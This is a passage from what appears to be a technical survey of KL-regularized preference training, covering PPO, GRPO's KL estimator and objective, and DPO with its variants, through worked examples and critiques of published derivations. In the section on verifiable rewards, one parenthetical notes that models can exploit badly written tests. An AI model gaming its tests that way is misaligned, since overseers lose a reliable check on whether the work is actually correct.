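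These findings concern how close a model stays to the reference, which is not the same as the effect of adding a KL penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge test. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points, while GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty (β = 0 instead of 0.05) made little difference except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. The researchers attribute GRPO's advantage to training on the model's own current answers. They found that supervised training also caused much less forgetting when it used answers the model regenerated at the start of each pass through the data.

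Divergence also predicted forgetting less reliably in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52, and some larger shifts caused less forgetting than smaller ones. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a stronger exception, in which reinforcement learning preserved more old abilities than supervised training despite a larger divergence. But they studied one 3-billion-parameter model, started the reinforcement learning from the supervised model, and measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, so their study does not directly test Shenfeld's result. Even so, it is too early to treat the relationship as a law, as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) does by assuming a "KL-forgetting law" in its proofs.

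Adding the penalty to supervised training doesn't reliably help either. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tried three strengths of reverse KL penalty while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions. A weak penalty left forgetting almost unchanged. Stronger ones could slow learning of the new task without restoring the old abilities.

One likely reason is that developers usually apply the penalty only to prompts from the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that keeping the divergence small on an old task limits the loss of performance on that task. Closeness on new prompts gives the same protection only if they resemble the old ones. InstructGPT's penalty kept the model close to its reference on customers' prompts, which differ from the prompts that test reading comprehension. This could explain why raising β failed to restore the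 model's reading comprehension, while continued training on ordinary pretraining text worked better.

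## Whether PPO and GRPO training solves the stated problem

Developers can't compute the tilted policy for a language model because there are too many possible responses. Zeng and colleagues point out that the same problem prevents them from computing the expected reward and the KL divergence. Developers therefore work from samples. The policy generates some responses, training shifts its weights slightly in the direction that should raise the objective, and the process repeats.

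### Estimating the gradient from samples

That direction is the gradient, written ∇. For a single prompt, the expected reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all responses, and changing the weights changes only the probabilities. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇ ln π(y), the gradient of the sum is itself an average over the policy's own responses:

∇E[ r(y) ] = sum over all y of r(y) · ∇π(y) = E[ r(y) · ∇ ln π(y) ]

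A few hundred responses are enough for a rough estimate of this average. The KL penalty fits in easily, as a deduction from each response's reward:

∇(objective) = E[ ( r(y) − β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − b ) · ∇ ln π(y) ]

The baseline b can be any number that doesn't depend on the response. It doesn't change the average of the gradient estimate, because probabilities sum to one, so E[ ∇ ln π(y) ] is zero. A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. If b is the average of the penalized rewards, the expression in large parentheses is the response's advantage, which is how much its penalized reward exceeds that average.

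In the three-answer example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy's average reward is 0.5. At the start of training the penalty is zero, so the advantages are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Training makes A less likely and the other two more likely. Once the policy reaches the tilted policy for β = 1, all three answers have the same penalized reward, 0.767, so every advantage is zero and training stops.

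So policy-gradient training has the right optimum but may not reach it. Suppose one response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 2 higher than all the others. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy would give this response more than 99% of the time. But training would sample it about once in a million attempts, so the policy would probably never receive the higher reward.

### What PPO adds

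PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, refines this procedure by estimating an advantage for each token and limiting how far the policy moves on each batch of responses.

In each round, the reward model scores the policy's responses, and the KL penalty applies token by token. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the penalty for each token as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The penalty for the whole response is the sum of these token penalties.

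A second network, the critic, predicts the final score from the prompt and the tokens written so far. If its prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a token, that token's advantage is roughly 0.3, ignoring the penalty. PPO then uses the batch for several updates, maximizing the following for each token:

min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ],  where ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

A is the token's advantage, and π_old is the policy that generated the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. If ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 under π_old, raising it above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective further. The probability can still rise above 0.12, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

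The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimizer for the objective. But *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) calls PPO's motivation heuristic and its handling of the KL constraint ad hoc. The paper's alternative method maximized the objective about as well as PPO, but language-model judges consistently preferred the alternative's answers. Two methods can therefore solve the stated problem equally well and still differ in the quality of their answers.

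### What REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO remove

PPO usually needs four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so removing it saves a lot of memory.

| Method | What a response's reward is compared with | Clipped updates | Where the KL penalty usually goes |
|---|---|---|---|
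| PPO | The critic's predictions | Yes | In the reward |
| REINFORCE | Nothing, in the basic version | No | In the reward |
| RLOO | The average reward of other responses to the prompt | No | In the reward |
| GRPO | The average reward of the group, then divided by its standard deviation | Yes | In the loss, as a separate term |

REINFORCE uses the plain sampled gradient described above. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each with the rest. PPO's limits on policy updates were designed for settings where the gradient estimate is very noisy, and Zeng and colleagues cite the argument of RLOO's inventors that fine-tuning a language model isn't noisy enough to justify them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group of responses, but keeps PPO's clipping. It removes PPO's critic, not the reward model, which can still supply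 the rewards, although Zeng and colleagues say that GRPO doesn't require an estimated reward model.

The two baselines are nearly the same, since subtracting the mean reward of all G responses gives (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. If the model gets a prompt right half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages. If the model gets a prompt right 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the advantages grow tenfold. Relative to the stated objective, GRPO gives the second prompt five times as much weight as the first.

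### Closeness to the last policy and to the reference

Clipping and the KL penalty both keep the policy close to another policy, and authors sometimes confuse them. Clipping uses the policy that generated the latest batch, which changes every round, whereas the KL penalty uses the reference policy, which normally stays fixed.

Clipping alone therefore doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many rounds. A token whose probability rises by 20% each round becomes about a thousand times as likely after 38 rounds. Unlike the KL penalty, clipping also doesn't change which policy training converges to, because once the policy stops changing, the ratio is 1 for every token and there is nothing to clip.

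The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the KL penalty similar in spirit to PPO's limit on updates, which is reasonable as a loose analogy. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to use tools while reasoning, makes the stronger claim that clipping prevents excessive deviation from the reference policy. But it sets the KL coefficient β to zero, so its objective does not include the reference policy.

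KL divergence can also measure the distance from a recent policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, with no reference model, and penalized divergence from the policy that generated the current batch. Without this penalty, GRPO's error rose during training on tasks with rare rewards. This is evidence that steady updates matter, but it doesn't show whether staying near a reference model helps.

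He and colleagues combine the two kinds of closeness in one objective by dividing the KL penalty between the initial policy, with weight α, and the current policy, with weight 1 − α. For each update, this is equivalent to one KL penalty toward a blend of the two policies, and the blend changes as training proceeds. If every update were exact, training would converge to the ordinary tilted policy with β replaced by αβ, and the penalty toward the current policy would affect only the speed of convergence.

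In the helpfulness tests, judged by Qwen2-72B-Instruct, PPO with both penalties beat the initial model in 88.4% of comparisons, compared with 80.9% for standard PPO. A weaker effective penalty could explain part of this gain. But PPO with both penalties also achieved higher reward than standard PPO at the same divergence from the initial model. No policy can achieve higher reward than the tilted policy at a given divergence, so standard PPO must not have reached the best available trade-off between reward and divergence.

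### The problem that GRPO solves instead

Even perfect optimization wouldn't bring GRPO in its original form to the tilted policy. One reason is the way it estimates the KL divergence. Researchers commonly use two estimates for a sampled response:

k1 = ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

k3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Both k1 and k3 average to the true divergence, and k3 usually varies less between responses. GRPO adds k3 to the loss, and the training software differentiates it while treating the sampled responses as fixed. The resulting gradient omits the effect of the weights on which responses the policy produces. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that an accurate estimate of the divergence can therefore produce the wrong gradient. Differentiating k1 in this way gives only noise that averages to zero.

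With k3, the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference, but with the wrong strength. The correct gradient multiplies ∇ ln π(y) by ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], whereas GRPO's multiplies it by 1 − π_ref(y)/π(y). A positive number in the table means the penalty pushes that response's probability down.

| Policy's probability relative to the reference | Correct penalty | GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | −4.6 | −99 |
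| 1/10 | −2.3 | −9 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 0.999 |

The two versions agree near the reference, and *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO's as a first-order approximation. Farther from the reference, GRPO's version corrects very weakly when a response has become far too common and very strongly when one has become rare.

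Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this leads, ignoring clipping and treating each response as a single choice. Training stops when the advantage A(y) minus β times GRPO's penalty is the same for every response. Both quantities average zero under the policy, so the common value must be zero, and rearranging gives:

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β)

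The tilted policy instead multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the advantages are rewards minus their average, GRPO's solution is the policy for a forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), described earlier. (Both papers call this divergence "reverse", while other authors use the names the other way round.)

Dividing by the standard deviation σ has the further effect of replacing β with βσ. In the three-answer example with β = 1 and very large groups, the solutions are:

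| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tilted policy | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| GRPO without division by σ | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| GRPO | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

As the policy concentrates on one answer, σ shrinks and so does the effective penalty. At β = 0.1, C's share is 94% without dividing by σ and about 99% with it, so the division removes much of the variety that a forward penalty would have preserved.

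The division also discards information about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose a prompt has two answers, equally likely under the reference, with rewards of 1.00 and 1.01. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a popular training library, the tilted policy chooses the better answer 56% of the time. GRPO's solution chooses it 98% of the time with groups of two and more than 99.9% with very large groups. A reward of 100 for the better answer would give the same result, because with only two answers GRPO uses the order of the rewards and ignores the distance between them, which reward models are built to estimate.

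### Whether the correct gradient works better

PPO usually puts k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient when the current policy generated the responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that adding half the square of k1 to the loss is equivalent. Reusing old responses requires a further correction for how likely the current policy is to generate them, and Liu, Liu and colleagues say that GRPO-style implementations commonly omit it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which correction each form of the penalty needs.

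Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on newly generated responses to mathematics problems, used an automatic check as the reward, and compared four versions of the KL penalty.

| Estimate and position | Correct gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (PPO) | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No | Often unstable |
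| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | No | Stable |

At β = 0.05, PPO's version of the penalty, which has the correct gradient, produced better final models than GRPO's, which has an incorrect one. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which weren't part of the training. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The two penalties aren't equally strong at the same β, so the incorrect gradient may not fully explain the difference. Lower values of β, which weaken the penalty, gave better results on these tasks with both versions.

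Training was sometimes unstable without a penalty when the responses came from much older versions of the policy, and either of the two stable forms of the penalty helped.

Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's solution would be in line with RLHF's if GRPO corrected its penalty to account for the difference between the current policy and the one that wrote the responses, and stopped dividing by the standard deviation. DeepSeek, which developed GRPO, includes both changes in the formulas in its *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) report. DeepSeek says it corrected the penalty to make training more stable, because the original could produce unbounded updates for tokens that had become much less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy.

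This correction still doesn't fully restore the stated objective, because it works on each token separately and the objective concerns whole responses. An opening token may lead to a passage that the reference model would rarely write, but the penalty for that token reflects only the divergence at that token. Shah and colleagues note that correcting whole responses instead would make the estimates very noisy when responses are long.

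### Verifiable rewards and the missing penalty

When an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, replaces the reward model, the KL penalty is less necessary as protection against errors in the reward. A correct answer remains correct however unusual the response is. (Models can still exploit badly written tests.)

Several recipes therefore drop the penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues cite DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose developers removed the penalty to improve performance. *DeepTool* includes the KL term in its loss but multiplies it by zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, omits the penalty because the policy and the reference together didn't fit in the memory of its two-GPU setup. But *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, keeps a frozen reference and a KL coefficient of 0.1 to prevent overoptimization. *DeepSeek-V3.2*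 varies the penalty's strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

A compromise called ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that this solves the performance problem while preserving stability. If each stage between replacements reached its tilted policy exactly, ten stages at β = 1 would end at the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1. With enough replacements, the penalty still controls the pace of training but no longer keeps the model close to where it began.

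The penalty's other purpose, preserving qualities the reward doesn't measure, is still relevant. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained only on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepSeek dealt with this in R1 by adding later stages of supervised and preference-based training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* instead rewards language consistency directly and penalizes length. These rules reflect their developers' views of a good answer, so the reward still includes some preferences even though no rater compared answers.

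Surveys disagree about whether this kind of training is alignment. Zeng and colleagues include it, but Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, place human and AI feedback in the alignment phase of a model's development and verifiable rewards in the reasoning phase, though they also say that verifiable rewards contribute to alignment. That is plausible in a limited sense, because someone who asks for a working program wants one that passes its tests. But a test of correctness can't show whether the person should get help with the program at all, so separate phases seem clearer.

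*DeepSeek-V3.2* merges reasoning, agent and "human alignment" training into a single stage with one algorithm. Rules score the reasoning and agent tasks, while a reward model scores general requests against criteria specific to each prompt. The part that DeepSeek calls alignment differs from the rest only in its prompts, the source of its reward and the strength of the KL penalty.

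## DPO and its variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it from the tilted policy, the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, and wrote that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective" as RLHF. This is true under conditions that real training rarely meets in full.

### From the tilted policy to a loss

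The derivation starts from the formula for the tilted policy π*, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · ln Z(x)

Z(x) is too large a sum to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β · ln Z(x), so the term cancels:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ( β · ln[π*(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_1|x)] − β · ln[π*(y_2|x)/π_ref(y_2|x)] )

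Language models can compute every probability in this expression. The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of π*, and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

loss(π) = − average over pairs of ln σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ),  where r̂(x, y) = β · ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward, and the loss is the usual reward-model loss with r̂ in place of r. In the three-answer example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the tilted policy gives them implicit rewards of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is too low by β · ln Z, but the differences between them are unchanged, so the policy predicts the rater's choices correctly.

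Each training step makes the preferred response y_w more likely relative to the rejected response y_l. The size of the step is proportional to β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), which is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Training requires only the policy, the frozen reference model and the dataset, and the policy doesn't have to generate any responses.

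### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

In their derivation, Liu and colleagues write that the reference model "implicitly" builds the KL constraint into the DPO loss, but they don't state the conditions this requires, of which there are at least three.

DPO and RLHF are usually said to have the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) proves that a weaker condition is enough. The two methods have the same optimum whenever some finite reward fits the preferences best, even if the preferences violate Bradley-Terry. When they do violate it, both methods share the same error, and their shared optimum may not reflect what raters want.

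The policy must also be able to represent the solution, which a network with a fixed number of weights may not be able to do.

Finally, the pairs must cover the relevant responses. In an example from Azar and colleagues, three answers are equally likely under the reference policy, but the dataset compares only the first two. The data determine the ratio between those two probabilities but not the third probability, so infinitely many policies fit equally well, and only one of them is the tilted policy.

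### Labels that all point one way

If raters always prefer one answer to another, no finite difference between the two answers' rewards fits the data best. To predict a 99% preference at β = 0.1, DPO has to multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 10^20. To predict a 100% preference, it has to reduce the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more certain.

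People rarely agree unanimously on which answer is better, but a dataset with one label per pair makes it look as if they do. If people split 80–20 on a pair, its single label records a 100% preference. Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three answers, with each pair compared once and the results forming a consistent ranking. DPO converged to always giving the top answer at every β they tried.

A reward model trained on the same labels would also fit them best with infinite rewards. In practice, developers regularize reward models, which therefore underfit the labels and give moderate scores, so the KL penalty can keep the policy near the reference. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this regularization by skipping the reward model. Raheja and Pochhi instead attribute DPO's overfitting to the KL constraint holding only at the optimal solution and not during training. With one-sided labels,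 the reverse is closer to the truth, because the optimal policy ignores the reference and the policy stays near it only if training stops before the optimum.

### β as a step size

When training stops early, the outcome depends on how fast the policy was changing, and β affects that too. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β has two roles in the loss. It sets the preference scale, meaning how large a change in probabilities corresponds to a given strength of preference. It also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller β means smaller steps.

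Kruzhilov models training on a pair as stopping when the gradient falls below some threshold t. The log-odds between the two answers will then have shifted from their reference value by:

shift = (1/β) · ln(β/t − 1)

If β is below 2t, the initial gradient is too small to move the policy. The policy moves farthest when β is about 4.6t, and less as β increases further. This contradicts the usual advice that lowering β always lets the policy move farther from the reference.

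Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained by plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, showed the same pattern. The KL divergence from the reference reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at the smallest values of β the policy barely moved. From an estimate of t, Kruzhilov places the end of the dead zone at about β = 0.0012 and the peak at about 0.0028, so the usual advice holds only above the peak. Optimizers that rescale the gradient, such as AdamW, hide much of the effect. Two runs with different β can have nearly identical loss curves even when their divergences differ several-fold. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss with the same optimum, in which β no longer changes the step size directly.

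### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

For a fixed reference model, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it can fall while both become less likely, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. For example, if the reference gives the chosen response a probability of 0.30 and the rejected response 0.20, and training changes these to 0.15 and 0.01, the loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to about 0.10. But the chosen response is now half as likely, and the total probability of all other responses has grown from 0.50 to 0.84.

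A fall in the chosen answer's probability isn't always a mistake. In the three-answer example, raters prefer B to A, but the tilted policy at β = 0.1 lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.0001 because C is even better. Whether a fall is a mistake depends on which responses gain the probability, and DPO's training data doesn't cover most of them.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can favor answers missing from the preference data. In its example, there are three possible answers, and the dataset contains only one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The reference policy gives each of these two a probability of 0.5 and never produces the third. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss. PPO can't arrive at this policy, because the KL penalty for the third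 answer would be infinite. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data.

They use the three-answer example to prove that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those DPO can find. But the proof depends on the third answer having a reference probability of exactly zero, and language models give almost every string some probability. If that probability is positive, a reward model trained on that one comparison could give the third answer an enormous reward, and the exact RLHF solution could then be the same bad policy. PPO's practical advantage is that it samples its own responses. If it drifts toward an unseen answer with an ordinary reward score, the KL penalty pushes it back toward the reference policy. DPO lacks this correction because it never samples that answer.

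Raheja and Pochhi call this difference a "coverage separation": offline methods require data on everything the policy might produce, while online reinforcement learning requires data only on what the best policy would produce. They attribute it to online methods' ability to explore high-reward responses. That is only part of the reason, since PPO's new responses come without new human labels and the reward model still has to extrapolate.

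Some DPO variants add the missing KL penalty. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the fixed dataset and adds a KL term estimated from fresh responses. In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add both a KL term and PPO's clipping, because they find that repeated passes over a fixed dataset make the divergence grow uncontrollably. They also prove that clipping bounds the divergence from the previous policy. But the proof assumes limits on the probability ratios only for responses in the dataset, and this doesn't restrict how far the probabilities of other responses can move. The KL term therefore seems the more important addition.

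### Limited policies

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can fail even with unlimited, noise-free Bradley-Terry data that include every answer. Their example has three answers, D, E and F, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each answer equal probability. The trained policy has one parameter, and raising it multiplies the odds of D against F and divides the odds of E against F by the same factor.

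Nearly all the comparisons are between D and F, and raters prefer D. To fit these choices, DPO has to raise D relative to F, which also lowers E, the best answer. At β = 10, the policies are:

| Policy | D (reward 2) | E (reward 3) | F (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 2.02 |

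In this example, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. RLHF moves the policy in the opposite direction because it maximizes average reward instead of fitting the recorded choices. DPO would also have improved the policy if most of the comparisons had been between D and E. Its solution therefore depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset, even when every label is accurate.

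A real network has billions of parameters, so its limits are surely less severe. To measure the effect in practice, Gopalan and colleagues built AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The original model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. The corrections could also help by absorbing noisy labels, so AuxDPO's larger gain doesn't prove that limited policies were the problem.

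Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyze whether RLHF or DPO performs better when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. They assume unlimited data and judge each policy by the KL-regularized objective with the true reward.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the tilted policy? | Result |
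|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

They checked these predictions by training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model with RLHF and with an online version of DPO. RLHF did better when they limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and DPO did better when they limited the reward model by training only its last layers.

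Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be the limited one because its task is harder. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token based on how the rest of the response is likely to turn out. This difference also affects how much data each method needs. In a two-token example where the reward depends on only k of d features, the error of the best reward estimate from n comparisons shrinks in proportion to k · ln d / n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the first quantity is about 14 times smaller. However, achieving the reward estimate's rate requires an estimator that is impractical to compute at scale, and the bound for the practical alternative is too loose to prove an advantage. Their experiments, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, are more persuasive. Ordinary reward models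 predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

### IPO and the two versions of ΨPO

Azar and colleagues also proposed a general objective called ΨPO, which works with preference probabilities directly:

maximize over π:  E[ Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from whatever process generated the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ(q) = ln[q/(1 − q)] and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. This function goes to infinity as q approaches 1, which causes the problem with one-sided labels.

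Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q instead. It is still KL-regularized reward maximization, with an answer's win rate as the reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the exact solution can't change the odds between two answers by more than a factor of e^(1/β). If two answers are equally likely under the reference and raters always prefer the first, DPO gives the first every time, whatever β is. IPO gives it 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1.

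On a dataset, IPO minimizes the following, where h is how far the log-odds between the chosen and rejected answers have shifted from their reference value:

loss = average over pairs of ( h − 1/(2β) )²

IPO's loss penalizes shifts that are too large or too small, so IPO can fit a pair perfectly and still favor the rejected answer, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. At β = 0.1 the target shift in log-odds is 5, so this happens whenever the reference prefers the rejected answer by more than about 148 to 1. Arguably, a penalty for moving away from the reference should have this effect.

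Like DPO, IPO does not account for responses outside the dataset. It controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities, but not how far either probability has moved from its reference value. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) identifies this limitation in both methods. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the dataset omits some responses, a policy can minimize the IPO loss while its KL divergence from the reference is unbounded.

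Raheja and Pochhi present ΨPO as the framework that unifies their survey and credit it to Azar and colleagues, but their definition is a different formula:

loss = average over pairs of Ψ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) )

The original objective applies Ψ to a preference probability, averages over the policy's own responses, and includes an explicit KL penalty. The survey's version applies a convex Ψ to the gap between implicit rewards, averages over a fixed dataset, and has no KL term. This version is convenient for comparing losses, but it doesn't show what a method maximizes or that the original objective penalizes drift toward responses outside the dataset.

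The survey also gives IPO a target of 1 for β · h, where Azar and colleagues have 1/2. Doubling the target has the same effect as halving β, so anyone who copied the survey's loss would get a weaker penalty than intended. Winata and colleagues give both the original objective and the correct target. Raheja and Pochhi say that KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are also special cases of ΨPO, but their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. KTO doesn't use pairs, and SimPO and ORPO have no reference policy, so none of the three fits the ΨPO formula.

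### KTO, SimPO, ORPO and online DPO

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) changes the feedback. Instead of comparing two responses, raters label single responses as good or bad. The method borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Liu, Jiang and colleagues write the loss as:

loss = λ_D · average over good responses of [1 − σ(r̂ − z)] + λ_U · average over bad responses of [1 − σ(z − r̂)]

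KTO's baseline z estimates, from each batch, how far the policy has drifted from the reference, and the two λ weights let developers weight good and bad labels differently. Responses have the most influence when their implicit reward is close to z and little influence when it is far above or below, so KTO largely ignores labels that it already fits well or fits very badly. Ignoring badly fitted labels could help when they are mistakes but hurt when they are correct and difficult to learn. KTO still uses a reference policy, but it maximizes a bounded utility rather than reward minus a KL penalty.

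Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and its loss pushes the chosen answer's reward above the rejected one's by a margin γ. Averaging keeps length from dominating the reward. For example, a 100-token answer with a total log-probability of −80 is less likely than a 50-token answer with −50, but its average per token is higher (−0.8 against −1.0). Nothing in the loss measures distance from the starting model, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves.

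Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also uses no reference model. Its loss combines the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer with a term that favors the chosen answer's odds over the rejected one's, so developers can do supervised and preference training in one stage. The supervised term counteracts likelihood displacement by rewarding higher probability for the chosen answer. It also keeps the policy close to the chosen answers in the dataset, which may be quite unlike what the original model would have written.

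Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but collects preference pairs from the current policy during training. Shi and colleagues show that, with a suitable sampling scheme, this loss approximates the KL-regularized objective if the implicit rewards are already close to the true ones. The approximation gets worse as rewards grow, and in their experiments RLHF began to outperform online DPO as they increased the scale of the reward.

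| Method | Change from DPO | Does it still maximize reward near a reference? |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Uses win rates in place of Bradley-Terry scores | Yes, if the data cover the relevant responses |
| KTO | Uses good or bad labels and a bounded utility | No, though it measures drift from a reference |
| SimPO | Removes the reference and averages over length | No |
| ORPO | Removes the reference and adds supervised training | No |
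| Online DPO | Collects pairs from the current policy | Yes, if the policy can represent the solution |

### PPO, offline DPO and online DPO compared

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They reported that it controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, repeat the sentiment and summarization findings accurately in their introduction but omit the model size. Shi and colleagues argue that PPO was at a disadvantage in one of these comparisons because its reward model was weak. The reward model started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data.

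Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year later. PPO beat DPO in all of their tests, which ranged from dialogue to competitive programming and included models of up to 34 billion parameters. They credit their use of normalized advantages, large batches, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Because that reference moves, their best version of PPO was not staying close to a fixed one, so its success only weakly supports the objective as the surveys write it.

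The best-known result from Xu's team compares PPO with AlphaCode, an earlier DeepMind system, rather than with DPO. On the CodeContests programming benchmark, their PPO model solved 22.4% of problems when it could submit 10 of 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode. The experiment that Zeng and colleagues cite does compare PPO with DPO, and it also favored PPO. Shi and colleagues' theory favors RLHF when the reward is perfect, and they attribute part of the PPO advantage that Xu's team found to tasks of that kind.

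Online versions of DPO usually beat the offline version, and the common explanation is that the policy learns from its own mistakes. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tests another explanation. In the iterative form of DPO it studies, developers first train a separate preference model on the original pairs. The policy then generates several responses to each prompt, the preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the policy on these new pairs.

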